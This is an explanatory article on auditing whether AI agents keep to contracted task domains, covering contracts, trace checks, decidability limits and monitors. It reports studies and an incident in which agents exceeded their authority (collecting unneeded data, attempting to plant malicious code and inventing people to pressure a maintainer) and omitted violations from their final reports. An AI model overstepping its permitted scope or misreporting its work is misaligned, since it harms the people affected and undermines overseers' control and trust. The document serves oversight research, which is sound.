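# Checking whether an AI agent stays within its contracted task domain: decidability, audit and limits

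## What does it mean for an agent to stay within its contracted domain?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps and acts through tools such as file access, email or a payment system. Organisations mostly use agents for bounded jobs such as sorting customer requests, reviewing code or processing invoices. Someone then has to be able to tell whether the agent kept to its job, usually from a log alone, because the agent may have run overnight or thousands of times in a month with nobody watching.

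Domain monitoring uses such a log to determine reliably whether the agent stayed within its domain. It draws on software engineering, where programmers have for decades attached "contracts" to pieces of code, stating what must be true before and after the code runs. It also draws on access control and on the theory of computation, the study of which questions a program can always answer.

### The contract and an example

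The contract is an explicit statement of the agent's task, permitted actions, limits and expected deliverable. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) divides it into seven parts: inputs, outputs, the skills the agent may use, a resource budget, a time limit, success criteria and conditions for stopping. The skills clause bars an agent contracted for data analysis from calling a payment service, even if it has the technical means. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) uses five parts, including a class of acceptable outcomes and a procedure for grading what the agent did. The most important part here is the domain specification, which states, in a form that someone can check, which outputs and actions belong to the job.

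One example is an agent in accounts payable, the office that pays a company's suppliers. It reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders (the company's records of what it ordered), drafts payments and writes a short memo on each invoice. Proposals for such agents are now common. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) outlines one that prepares payments but may not release them above a threshold or alter supplier data. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test suite for general-purpose agents, includes a task in which the agent matches six invoices line by line against orders and delivery records. The domain specification for the example agent is as follows.

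1. The agent reads invoices from one folder, "Incoming", and opens no other files.
2. It may look up purchase orders and the supplier register, and may change neither.
3. It drafts payments and never releases them. The drafts for any one invoice total at most 5,000 euros.
4. Each draft names an invoice from the folder, the purchase order that matches it, and a payee who is on the supplier register at that moment.
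5. It writes one memo per invoice, of up to 150 words, about that invoice.
6. Any other action is outside the domain.

Suppose an invoice for 3,200 euros arrives from a registered furniture supplier. The agent stays within its domain when it finds the purchase order, drafts a payment of 3,200 euros and writes a 90-word memo. On another invoice the supplier's bank account has changed, and the agent edits the supplier register so that the payment will go through. That edit is outside its domain, even if the agent meant to help. On a third invoice, the agent's query to the supplier register times out and it drafts a payment of 1,900 euros anyway. The supplier may well be registered, but unless someone kept a copy of that day's register, nobody can tell from the record whether the agent stayed within its domain.

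### From a record to a verdict

The record in question is the trace: the finite, ordered list of what the agent did, with its tool calls, their arguments, the results and the final output. *Soteria* (2026), a system for planning agents' actions under formal rules, writes the tool calls in a trace as

σ = ⟨(a₁, x₁, r₁), …, (aₖ, xₖ, rₖ)⟩

where aᵢ is the tool, xᵢ its arguments and rᵢ the result that came back. Rules then become statements about such lists. One of *Soteria*'s own examples requires that every cancellation of a reservation come after a lookup of the same reservation. Real logs are untidier than this, so a step called extraction first turns them into typed events, for instance "draft payment; invoice 2041; supplier 118; 3,200 euros".

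A domain-membership check is a procedure that takes an output or trace and a domain specification, and returns a verdict of in domain, out of domain, or indeterminate. A single event outside the specification puts the whole trace outside. If no event is clearly outside but the record doesn't settle whether one of them is, as with the register that timed out, the verdict is indeterminate. Song rightly insists on this third value. A lookup that ran and found nothing is different from a lookup that failed, and software that silently turns the failure into "no" or "zero" produces a confident verdict from missing evidence. Song counts an indeterminate result as a failure for safety rules, but for quality rules leaves it out of the tally and reports it separately.

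A question is decidable when some algorithm halts with the correct yes or no on every input of the stated kind. Whether the drafts for invoice 2041 exceed 5,000 euros is decidable because the trace is finite, so the addition ends, but some questions about a domain have no such algorithm. A check is offline when it runs on a stored record after the fact, without the agent. It comes too late to stop a bad payment, but anyone with the record can repeat it. ContrAgent, the framework in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), compiles contracts into finite automata, simple machines that read a trace one event at a time. It uses the same automata to enforce rules while the agent works and to grade traces afterwards.

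A check is auditable when a party who trusts neither the agent nor its operator can recompute the verdict and see what it is based on. Being able to rerun the program is not enough. If the company alone holds the log and can edit it, an outside accountant who reruns the check learns only that the company's program works on the company's file. A model-graded check is even harder to audit, because its verdict comes from a trained classifier or a language model rather than an explicit rule. The fifth line of the specification is a natural place to use one, since no simple rule can determine whether a memo is "about" an invoice.

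Checks also make two kinds of mistake. A miss is an out-of-domain case that the check passes, and a false alarm is an in-domain case that it flags. Both are most likely on near-misses, which are cases close to the domain's boundary that resemble cases on the other side. For example, two drafts of 4,000 euros for a single invoice of 8,000 each look fine alone, but together they break the third line. Testers estimate the error rates with held-out tests, which use labelled cases that nobody used to build or tune the check, and adversarial tests, which use cases made to fool it.

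### Domain, authority and quality

People who ask whether an agent "behaved" are often asking three separate questions: whether the task was the agent's job, whether the agent was allowed to do it, and whether the agent did it well.

An agent's permissions differ from its job because a login usually grants more access than the job requires. OAuth 2.0, the standard by which software obtains limited access to someone's account, expresses permissions as scopes such as "files.read". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that such a scope does not encode the task's purpose, the permitted recipients or the relevant documents. An accounts-payable agent with "files.read" could therefore open the payroll folder without triggering any access control, even though doing so is outside its domain. An agent can also lack authority for an action within its domain, for example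 if it drafts a payment to a registered supplier at the request of a trainee with no say over payments. Researchers often use "authorization" for both matters. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes a growing body of work that judges an action by its context, so the same action may be proper or a breach depending on who approved it and which goal it was meant to advance. The approval determines whether the agent had authority, while the goal bears on whether it stayed within its domain, and a tool call's arguments seldom include its purpose.

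Work quality is also separate from staying within the domain. The agent could satisfy all six lines and overlook that half the furniture never arrived, so staying within the domain is weak evidence of good work. An agent can also do good work and still step outside its domain. The benchmark in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) therefore judges each trace twice, once for whether the agent completed the task and once for whether it did anything outside its assignment. In one case, the agent's final response meets the completion criterion, but the agent also posted a forum reply outside its assignment along the way.

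### How often agents leave the domain

In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) built 30 web-security scenarios in which the agent must recover a secret code but can do so only by crossing a boundary the client has stated. In one, the agent receives an ordinary user's login to a helpdesk and has to find out whether that user can read a restricted ticket. The agent is supposed to try opening the ticket, but the client has forbidden it to reassign the ticket to itself through an internal address, which would reveal the code.

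An agent that submits the code proves that it committed a violation. For all other runs, a language-model judge checked the trace for forbidden calls. The estimated violation rate ranged from 13% to 66% of traces across eight models. Claude Opus 4.8 solved more of the unrestricted tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (81% against 71%) and stayed in scope about twice as often (70% against 34%), so the more capable model did not always commit more violations. The submitted codes exposed only 227 of the 558 violations in 1,440 restricted runs. Inspecting the deliverables alone would have missed the other 331, which the judge found in the traces.

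These rates are an upper bound by design, since no scenario offered an honest way to reach the goal. The judge also flagged too many violations. In a blinded audit of 100 traces, an expert upheld 36 of the 50 violations it flagged and found none that it had missed. People also have trouble judging such boundaries, and five human annotators were unanimous on only 68 of 100 traces.

Agents can overstep their bounds even when they could finish the task within them. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* with the Authorization Drift Benchmark, a set of 648 samples that each pair a sufficient way of finishing the task within bounds with a tempting shortcut outside them. The most capable of the 13 models they tested overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, mostly by collecting data that the task did not need. On 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded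 without overstepping, so most of this was avoidable. In one example, two agents completed the same task, which was to summarise a quarterly financial report for the marketing team. One read the report, sent the summary and stopped. The other also opened confidential board minutes and included next quarter's budget plans in its summary.

Most first oversteps seem to have been of this helpful sort. Three language-model judges looked at 600 runs with violations and classed 97.4% of the first ones as serving the task. That figure is uncertain because no human checked it and the judges' agreement was barely above chance on one standard measure, though that measure runs low when nearly every label is the same. The drift rates also need careful reading, because Cao and colleagues selected samples that tempted agents. They present the benchmark as a stress test and make no claim about how common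 drift is in ordinary use. A human auditor found a workable compliant path in only 14 of 20 samples. Their boundary also rests partly on unwritten professional norms, whereas a check against a contract can catch only what the contract covers. The accounts-payable specification includes its sixth line for this reason, so that the payroll folder and the board minutes are out of bounds even if nobody thought of them beforehand.

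Agents' out-of-scope actions have reached people outside the laboratory. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents had taken 19 out-of-scope actions on the open internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise (*Incident Report*). In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The agent's instructions did not specifically ban such tactics.

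For ordinary companies the evidence is thinner. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey of 202 technology and security leaders, 65% of whom had seen this happen. Analysts ran the survey for Cequence, a security company with an interest in the result, and respondents decided for themselves what counted as out of scope. Just over 46% could not easily produce a complete audit trail of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days. This may matter more than the 65% figure, because an agent's activity cannot be checked without a record of it.

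### Why an instruction is not a check

The easiest remedy is to write the boundary into the agent's instructions, which reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), putting the policy into the prompt cut the violation rate in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%, or 122 violations in 300 cases.

Agents can also follow instructions less reliably as a session goes on. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran a scripted debugging session in which each model read eight rules at turn 2. Some rules required something, such as an incident number in every response, and others forbade something, such as bullet points. In one model, Mistral Large 3, compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while the incident number appeared every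 time. The data don't support Gamage's broader conclusion that prohibitions in general decay. Of that model's four other bans, three still held in at least 93% of trials at turn 16 and the fourth in 77%. Another model, Gemma 4, broke almost no rules at any depth. All eight rules also concerned formatting, so nobody knows whether a ban on disclosing passwords would fade in the same way. Still, a supervisor who checked only for the incident number would have missed that Mistral Large 3 was breaking another rule from the same file.

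Forgetting doesn't fully explain the violations either. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested 12 open models in simulated workplaces where internal documents contained the rules. Almost all violations came after the agent had encountered the rule, and in most of the runs that the researchers judged, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Pressure to finish also increases violations. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026), a set-up that kept agents working until the task was complete raised violations from 38.9% to 68.8% across three open-weights models, and from zero to 27.1% in a commercial one. Caldwell and colleagues stated each boundary both as a casual message and as a formal brief with rules of engagement, and found that the formal wording made no consistent difference across models.

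A supervisor also cannot rely on what the agent says. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the AISI incident in simulation. The model behind most of the out-of-scope actions frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The agents in *Unfinished-Bench* often left their violations out of their final reports. An agent receives its instructions before the work starts, and they leave no evidence of whether it followed them. A check uses the trace, so its verdict does not depend on the agent's obedience, memory or candour, provided that something other than the agent wrote the trace.

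## Which questions about the domain can any program decide?

Before a company deploys the accounts-payable agent, it may want to know whether the agent will ever edit the supplier register. No algorithm can answer that question for every possible agent, however fast the computer. After the agent has run for a month, the company's accountant can check whether it did edit the register with one pass through a complete log.

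### Why no program can certify every agent in advance

Whether an agent will ever leave its domain depends on what its program does on every input it might meet. Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953, covers properties that depend on what a program does rather than on how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no algorithm can halt on every program with a correct answer about whether the program has it. The theorem applies to any language that can express every computation, as ordinary programming languages can. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) applies it to whether an agent accesses only approved interfaces and whether it stays within a refund limit.

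The underlying obstacle is Alan Turing's halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop. The proof takes a few steps.

1. Suppose an algorithm H could tell, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts on that input.
2. Someone could then write a program G that takes the code of any program, uses H to find out whether that program halts when it receives its own code as input, and does the opposite. G loops forever if H's answer is "halts", and halts if the answer is "never halts".
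3. Now run G on its own code. It halts exactly when H's answer is that it never will, so H is wrong about G. No such H exists.
4. Suppose instead that an algorithm C could tell, for every agent, whether it will ever leave its domain. Take any program M and input w, and build an agent that first runs M on w without touching any tool and then, if that run ever ends, edits the supplier register.
5. This agent leaves its domain exactly when M halts on w. C would therefore solve the halting problem, so C cannot exist either.

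In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) applies the same construction to a gatekeeper who reads programs and must stop any that would ever "open the safe". One of his examples, only a few lines long, goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. Test runs of up to a million steps all ended with the safe closed, but they do not settle whether a longer run would open it.

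The theorem rules out a method that works for all agents, but not a proof about one particular agent. Pérez-Acle shows that certifying violations can be easier than certifying safety. He considers rulebooks in which every approval or refusal comes with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. If a program opens the safe at step 4,012, that number is a certificate of the violation, because anyone can check it by running the program for 4,012 steps. But no rulebook can supply certificates for all the programs that never open the safe and for no others. For the requirement "every customer eventually gets an answer", no rulebook can certify all the compliant programs, and none can certify all the violating ones, since a customer who has waited a year might still get an answer tomorrow.

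Any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve at least one safe program, however many rules it has. Given such a rulebook, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches it for a certificate of the program's own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook contained that certificate, the program would find it and open the safe, so the rulebook would have approved an unsafe program. The search therefore never ends and the safe stays closed, which makes the program safe even though the rulebook doesn't approve it. The program is only a fixed amount longer than the rulebook's own checking code.

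Real agents run for a limited time on finite machines. With a budget of T steps, the question is decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and see what it does. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than that. A program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts, so any verdict reached well before the budget runs out is wrong about that program. Pérez-Acle built such an opponent for each of eight gatekeepers, including one that searched the code for the forbidden command and one that simulated half the budget. Only the gatekeeper that simulated the whole budget was right about its opponent. Finite memory doesn't guarantee a fast check either, because a machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, and an always-correct check may need on the order of 2ᵐ steps.

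These are worst cases, and ordinary programs seldom come near them. Among 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the greatest length tested, but a 128-step test missed none at any length. Language-model agents don't write random instructions, so we can infer little about them from these rates. Still, the contrast with the worst cases means that a test before deployment can be good evidence about a program, but poor evidence if someone wrote the program to defeat the test.

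A company can get a guarantee in advance by restricting the agent. It can approve only programs on a checkable list that includes every program it must accept and none it must refuse, even if the list leaves out some safe programs. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, works this way and rejects any program it cannot prove safe. Similarly, the company can withhold the tool that edits the register from the accounts-payable agent. A program with no instruction for an action cannot perform it, whatever else it computes, so the agent cannot edit the register, provided it has no other way to do so.

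### What makes the question about a finished trace decidable

A program can decide whether a trace left the domain if the domain specification is a computable test, meaning a procedure that halts with a verdict on every finite trace. The trace is a finite list of events that already exists, so the program only has to run the test on it. For instance, it can add up the drafts for each invoice without any theory of what the agent is or how it makes decisions.

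McCann builds a programming model around this change of question. Programs in the model cannot act directly and can only produce "intents", which are finite records of a proposed action, its target, its parameters and its context. A separate interpreter tests each intent against the policy before anything happens. McCann concedes that it is trivial that decidable tests on finite data are decidable. The important part is the design requirement that the language offer no other path to the outside world. An offline check similarly depends on a complete log. If the agent can open a network connection that the log doesn't capture, the check will give a correct answer about only the actions that were logged.

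A finite trace doesn't guarantee that a specification is decidable, because the specification may still depend on what the program could do later. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives an example in which a service lends a resource to programs it doesn't trust. A program announces when it has finished with the resource, and the announcement must be truthful. One test is to determine, at the moment of the announcement, whether the program could ever use the resource again. This amounts to the halting problem, even though the record so far is finite. Another test scans the record for any use after an announcement. Exactly the same programs satisfy both versions, but only the second is decidable.

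Contracts for agents can easily contain forward-looking clauses. Suppose an agent has to deliver a script, and the contract requires that the script never delete a customer record. The trace ends when the agent hands the script over, but the clause covers everything the script might do afterwards. The parties could instead require that the script contain no delete command, or that it run on a given set of test data without deleting anything. Both requirements are decidable, though neither means quite the same as the original clause.

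### Why a check that always halts can decide the wrong thing

A decidable check is easy to build. Take any trained classifier that gives a trace σ a score s(σ), and fix a threshold θ. The check "in domain if s(σ) ≥ θ" always halts, because computing the score takes a finite number of arithmetic operations. But it only determines whether the score reaches the threshold, and nothing in the arithmetic connects that to whether the agent kept to the contract. A check that returns "in domain" for every trace is also decidable, so a buyer learns almost nothing from a vendor's claim that its check is decidable.

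If traces have a maximum length and use a finite set of symbols, there are only finitely many of them. Some enormous lookup table therefore contains the right verdict for each trace, provided that the contract's meaning and the trace together determine one. Under that condition, even "the memo is about the invoice" is technically decidable. But nobody can write the table, so for traces of bounded length the difficulty is finding the right algorithm and having grounds to believe it is right.

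A useful requirement has to mention the contract's meaning. Let M(σ) be the verdict that the parties would have wanted for a trace σ, given what they meant by the contract. The check D should then satisfy two conditions:

- D halts with a verdict on every finite trace.
- D(σ) = M(σ) for every trace σ that the contract covers.

Programmers can often prove that a check halts, but they usually can't prove that it agrees with M, because M depends on what people intended and no one has written all of that down. The parties can read an explicit rule and argue about whether it captures what they meant, but they can do little with a classifier except test it on examples.

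Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that explicit rules have a similar weakness. One of its rules forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The formal rule refers to two kinds of event, Send and FileRead, and captures the requirement only if those labels cover every way of sending a message and every way of reading a file. There may be many ways to send, some deep in the system. A check that recognises only the email tool will give a definite verdict on every trace, but it will miss an agent that sends the file's contents in a calendar invitation.

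Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, builds this distinction into his mathematics. He considers an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. A daily cap on transfers to one recipient depends only on data in the tool calls, but a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients depends on a judgement about the text, which only a fallible judge can make. His guarantees for explicit rules therefore hold relative to an "oracle", which is assumed to answer the basic questions in the rules correctly. If a language model answers them instead, the guarantee no longer holds, although the logic of the rule is unchanged.

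Ray also had 23 fallible judges score 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a test suite for agents under attack. Of these instructions, 35 were malicious, and he set each judge's threshold so that it should miss at most 5% of them. Every judge ended up blocking everything, a policy that is decidable but useless. Much of this comes from the small sample, since he calibrated on only half of the 35 malicious instructions, too few for his method to certify a 5% miss rate for any judge, however good. But even with a 10% target, one of the stronger judges, Gemma-2-9B, blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

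### What a monitor can enforce and what a finished record can show

Most of the theory in this area grew out of a slightly different task, which is to stop a program before it breaks a rule. Schneider's paper asks which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and halts the program when it is about to commit a violation. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A set P of permitted executions is a safety property if every violation shows up after finitely many steps and no continuation can repair it. In symbols, for every execution σ outside P,

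∃i ∀τ : σ[..i]τ ∉ P

where σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ and τ is any continuation. "No Send after FileRead" qualifies, because once a message has gone out after a file read, nothing later can undo it. Schneider enforces it with a two-state automaton that starts in a "no file read yet" state, moves to a "file read" state at the first read, and has no permitted move for a Send from there.

The requirement that nobody waits forever for access to the printer is not a safety property, because no finite record can prove a violation. However long someone has waited, they might still get access. Setting a maximum waiting time makes the requirement a safety property, but a monitor still cannot enforce a limit in seconds, because time keeps passing after it stops the program. A monitor can therefore enforce only safety properties, and not all of them.

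Hamlen and colleagues added limits on computing power. They call a policy statically enforceable if an algorithm can accept or reject every program before it runs, and these are exactly the decidable properties of programs. For example, "halts within 100 steps" is statically enforceable, but "eventually halts" is not. Monitors can also enforce some undecidable policies. "Never writes to the disk's boot sector" is undecidable in advance, but a monitor can enforce it by intervening when the program is about to write there. Monitors can enforce at most the properties for which some procedure halts on every violating program but may run forever on compliant ones. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper has the same limitation, since it can confirm every opening of the safe but cannot clear every compliant program.

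That upper limit is too high, because Schneider's conditions include some policies whose violations a monitor can detect only when it is too late. The lent resource is an example. If a program uses the resource after announcing its release, the service may already have given it to someone else by the time the monitor notices. Hamlen and colleagues therefore require that the monitor be able to intervene in time and without breaking the policy itself.

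An offline check avoids several of these restrictions because it doesn't intervene. It can verify a waiting limit set in seconds by comparing timestamps. Ray gives the example "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", which no gate that must allow or block each action immediately can enforce. The confirmation can come only after the gate has let the payment through, and the gate cannot take the payment back. An accountant with the finished log can look for payments without a later confirmation. If the job is still running, a payment at the end of the log leaves the verdict indeterminate. The same is true of the accounts-payable agent's duty to write a memo on each invoice, which a check can settle only once the job has ended or a deadline has passed.

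### When a program can analyse the policy itself

The parties to a contract may also want to check the specification before any trace exists, for example by asking whether a given rule can ever be broken. If a drafting mistake makes a rule impossible to break, every agent will pass it, whatever it does. Programmers use tools called linters to catch this sort of error in code.

Ray proved that no linter can tell, for every policy in a sufficiently rich language, whether a rule can ever fire. His proof uses two-counter machines, very simple computers whose instructions can add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether it is zero. Given a suitable encoding, these machines can imitate any program, so no algorithm can decide in general whether one will halt. Ray translates each machine into a policy with the same two counters, which can reach the violation, and so make the rule fire, if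 and only if the machine halts. A linter that could always tell whether the rule can fire would therefore solve the halting problem.

Individual traces are still easy to check. Such a policy is deterministic and moves one step per event, so running it on a log of 10,000 events takes 10,000 steps. But no program can decide, for every such policy, whether there is a log, of any length, that would trigger it.

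Ray then identifies a restricted language in which the question is decidable. Policies in this language may remember a fixed number of values and test whether a new value equals one of them. They may also keep counters that only go up, including one for each recipient or invoice, and may compare a counter with a fixed number but not with another counter. The analysis is possible because how far a counter has passed its cap makes no difference, which leaves only finitely many values to distinguish, and because recipients don't affect one another's counters, so following just one is enough to find a violation involving any of them. The memory the analysis needs grows only polynomially with the size of the policy, but the running time may grow much faster.

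Many everyday rules fit, as the table shows. The first four rows follow Ray's own examples, and the last two break his restrictions.

| Rule | What a check must remember | Inside Ray's fragment? |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate before opening a record | Whether authentication has happened | Yes |
| Send nothing after the user revokes access | Whether access has ended | Yes |
| Drafts for one invoice total at most 5,000 euros | One rising total per invoice | Yes |
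| Transfers to one recipient stay under a daily cap | One rising total per recipient and day | Yes, if a trusted clock supplies the day |
| Open drafts, minus cancelled ones, stay under 20,000 euros | A total that rises and falls | No |
| Never more payments than delivery notes | Two totals, compared with each other | No |

A "no" in the table means only that the parties can't be sure a tool will always be able to analyse a long specification made of such rules. It is still easy to see that an agent could exceed the 20,000-euro limit, and a check can still apply that limit to a finished log. Keeping to the fragment seems a small restriction, since rising totals cover most caps and quotas. Ray's construction also sends any event that matches no rule to the violation state, as the final line of the accounts-payable specification does.

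### What one trace cannot settle

Hamlen and colleagues distinguish the computational obstacles discussed so far from failures of observation, in which the mechanism never receives the events it needs. More computing power cannot fix a failure of observation.

One question about the domain is where a value came from. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) studies a service that stores private data for many customers. A customer asks for her delivery address and the assistant states one. If the address belongs to someone else, the assistant has leaked it, but the text of the exchange may be the same either way. The formal rule is that one customer's private data must not affect what another customer sees, so a violation is a difference between two executions. Computer scientists call such rules 2-safety hyperproperties. Schneider had already excluded information flow from what a monitor can enforce,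 for the related reason that whether information flows in one execution depends on what happens in others.

Xu turns this into a limit on accuracy. Let P₀ be the distribution of traces when nothing leaks and P₁ the distribution when something does. Suppose a monitor approves the traces in a set A. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on clean and leaking traces, is

½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)] ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

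where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of traces. If clean and leaking traces have the same distribution, TV is 0 and no monitor can beat a coin toss. If they never overlap, TV is 1 and a perfect monitor exists.

To test monitors at TV = 0, Xu drew two values from the same pool and let a coin decide which one belonged to the customer. The coin was needed because in an earlier version with hand-written examples, the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Two language-model judges had missed this giveaway when they approved the benchmark. With the coin, nine language models scored at chance, which was the best possible result. At the other extreme, the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program that checked the value's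 type scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9%. In a further comparison, telling the models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. A model-graded check can therefore do poorly because the evidence is missing or because the model isn't using it, and only missing evidence limits every possible checker.

More evidence did help. The models stayed at chance (50.4%) when Xu asked them to imagine how the assistant would have answered if the other customer's data had been different, but they reached 90.0% when he actually reran the request with different data and gave them an explicit rule for comparing the answers. Six models that received the customer's true stored value and a comparison rule made no mistakes. An offline check cannot rerun the agent, so the practical option is to use the stored value. Someone has to log that value, or which database record the answer came from,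 while the agent is working.

A trace may also not show which real thing a name referred to. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, describe a coding agent whose job is to update one particular service, which it can reach only through an alias. In one run the alias points to the right service, and in another it points to a different one. The commands and responses are identical in both runs, so any monitor that reads only the trace must return the same verdict for both and be wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same trace doesn't help. The argument holds even if the monitor is not computable, so in this respect it is stronger than any argument based on the halting problem.

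Li and colleagues conclude from this and related results that human judgment is a structural requirement of autonomous AI systems that serve people. The theorem about records doesn't support so broad a conclusion. It applies only where two permitted runs have the same record but should get different verdicts, and they say this has to be established for each deployment. They note that applying it to membership in a domain would require a new pair of indistinguishable runs. They also accept that useful statistical guarantees can still be possible for narrower kinds of drift, given reference labels and suitable assumptions, and that the theorem's premise fails wherever the verdict can be computed from the record. In the alias example, a machine can remove the ambiguity by supplying an authenticated identifier for the service. Their case for human judgment rests mainly on the separate claim that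 people or institutions must authorise the goals and standards. That may well be right, but it is a claim about authority, which no theorem about indistinguishable records proves.

The theorem also assumes that the monitor must return yes or no. A domain-membership check can instead return "indeterminate" whenever the log contains an alias without an authenticated record of what the alias pointed to, which is easy to compute. Alternatively, the parties could write the contract so that the domain covers whatever the alias denotes, which would put both runs inside it. This simplifies the check by moving the risk to whoever controls the alias.

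The theorem still gives a precise test for what a log must contain. Li and colleagues show that a correct yes-or-no verdict based on a record σ and additional information Z exists if and only if all permitted runs with the same σ and Z have the same correct verdict. Whether a program can compute that verdict is a separate question. The log alone fails this test for the payment that the accounts-payable agent drafted after the register timed out. A saved copy of that day's register would be enough for Z, and a program could then check the payment with a single lookup.

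## Which contract terms can be turned into checkable rules?

Before a program can check the accounts-payable agent's trace, someone has to turn the six lines of its specification into tests on logged events. Some lines take a few minutes to translate, but others can't be turned into code without changing their meaning.

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the requirements in three test suites for specialised agents. Rules that don't rely on a model's judgement could enforce 74% of the requirements, and 95% of those enforceable requirements needed only simple checks, mostly on the values in a tool call. But these suites are unusually well specified. Of the 80 agent benchmarks they reviewed, 61% stated no requirements at all, and another 24% stated only goals such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining "unsafe".

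*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for their coding agents. Of the 1,361 rules in these files, 29% concerned a single event, such as a push to the project's main branch. Another 38% required checking a file's contents, 16% depended on several events together, and 17% concerned only the agent's reasoning or style. Outside that last group, only 26.4% of the rules named every file and command explicitly. The others referred to things like "the full test suite", which a program cannot recognise until someone names the command that runs the tests. Much of the work of translating rules into checks consists of filling in such details.

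### From permitted tools to purpose

The easiest clauses list tools and resources. If e stands for any event in the trace, the first and last lines of the accounts-payable specification become two rules:

- tool(e) is one of: open file, look up order, look up supplier, draft payment, write memo.
- If tool(e) is "open file", then path(e) is inside "Incoming".

The first line is meant to cover invoices, but it checks only a file's location, so a payroll sheet that a colleague saved in "Incoming" by mistake would pass. A list of tools can also miss what happens inside a permitted tool. Zheng and colleagues point out that a check on tool calls will miss a command inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. Their system, ActPlane, monitors the operating system instead, though its rules can also miss an unforeseen way of doing the same thing. An accounts-payable agent does not need to run scripts,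 so the parties can avoid this problem by withholding that tool.

Typed fields and value ranges are nearly as easy. The limit in the third line gives every draft payment the rule

0 < amount(e) ≤ 5,000 and currency(e) = EUR

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) extracts such rules from the technical descriptions of an agent's tools, for instance that a cancellation must include a reservation number. Rules of this kind don't check whether an amount is correct. A draft of 320 euros for an invoice of 3,200 euros passes, because 320 is a permissible number.

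The fourth line requires membership in a registry:

payee(e) ∈ Register(time(e))

Here Register(t) is the list of suppliers at time t. A rule that Sharma and colleagues extracted for an airline agent has the same form. It requires any payment method the agent uses to exist in the customer's profile. The registry rule treats every entry as genuine, so a payment to a fraudulent supplier passes once someone has registered that supplier. The fourth line also requires the purchase order that "matches" the invoice, and somebody has to decide whether matching means the same order number, supplier or amount. A tolerance of 2% on the amount would make the clause computable, but the contract doesn't specify one.

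Order and count constraints need several events. For each invoice i, the cap on drafts becomes

Σ amount(e) ≤ 5,000, summed over all drafts e that name invoice i

This catches the two drafts of 4,000 euros for one invoice. Ordinary permissions cannot catch them because, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains, access control prevents categories of action, not sequences. Some policy languages have the same weakness. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses Cedar, which keeps no memory of earlier requests, and leaves rules about order to future work. The translated cap also depends on invoice numbers, so a supplier who bills one delivery of 8,000 euros as two invoices of 4,000 gets the whole sum through. Whether that breaks the clause depends on why the parties wanted a limit. A rule about order can partly replace missing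 evidence. If nobody keeps copies of the register, the parties can require a successful lookup of the payee before each draft, although the register might change between the lookup and the draft.

Topic is much harder to turn into a checkable rule. The fifth line requires each memo to be about its invoice, and a crude rule would require the memo to contain the invoice number and the supplier's name, and no other invoice number. That rule would pass a memo that gives both and then discusses the office party, and it would reject a good memo explaining that this invoice corrects an earlier one, because the memo mentions the earlier number. A trained classifier may do better, but nobody can derive its verdict from an explicit rule.

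Purpose is even harder to check because the action itself often doesn't show it. The second line lets the agent look up suppliers, evidently so that it can process invoices. A rule could require that each supplier the agent looks up appear on an invoice it has already opened. This would flag an agent that browses the whole register, but not one that looks up the right supplier and later uses the bank details for something else. The system in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) has the same limitation. It turns a user's request into a short-lived certificate that narrows which tools the agent may use. The certificate is evidence for one decision about one action, and does not prove that every later use of the data serves the stated purpose.

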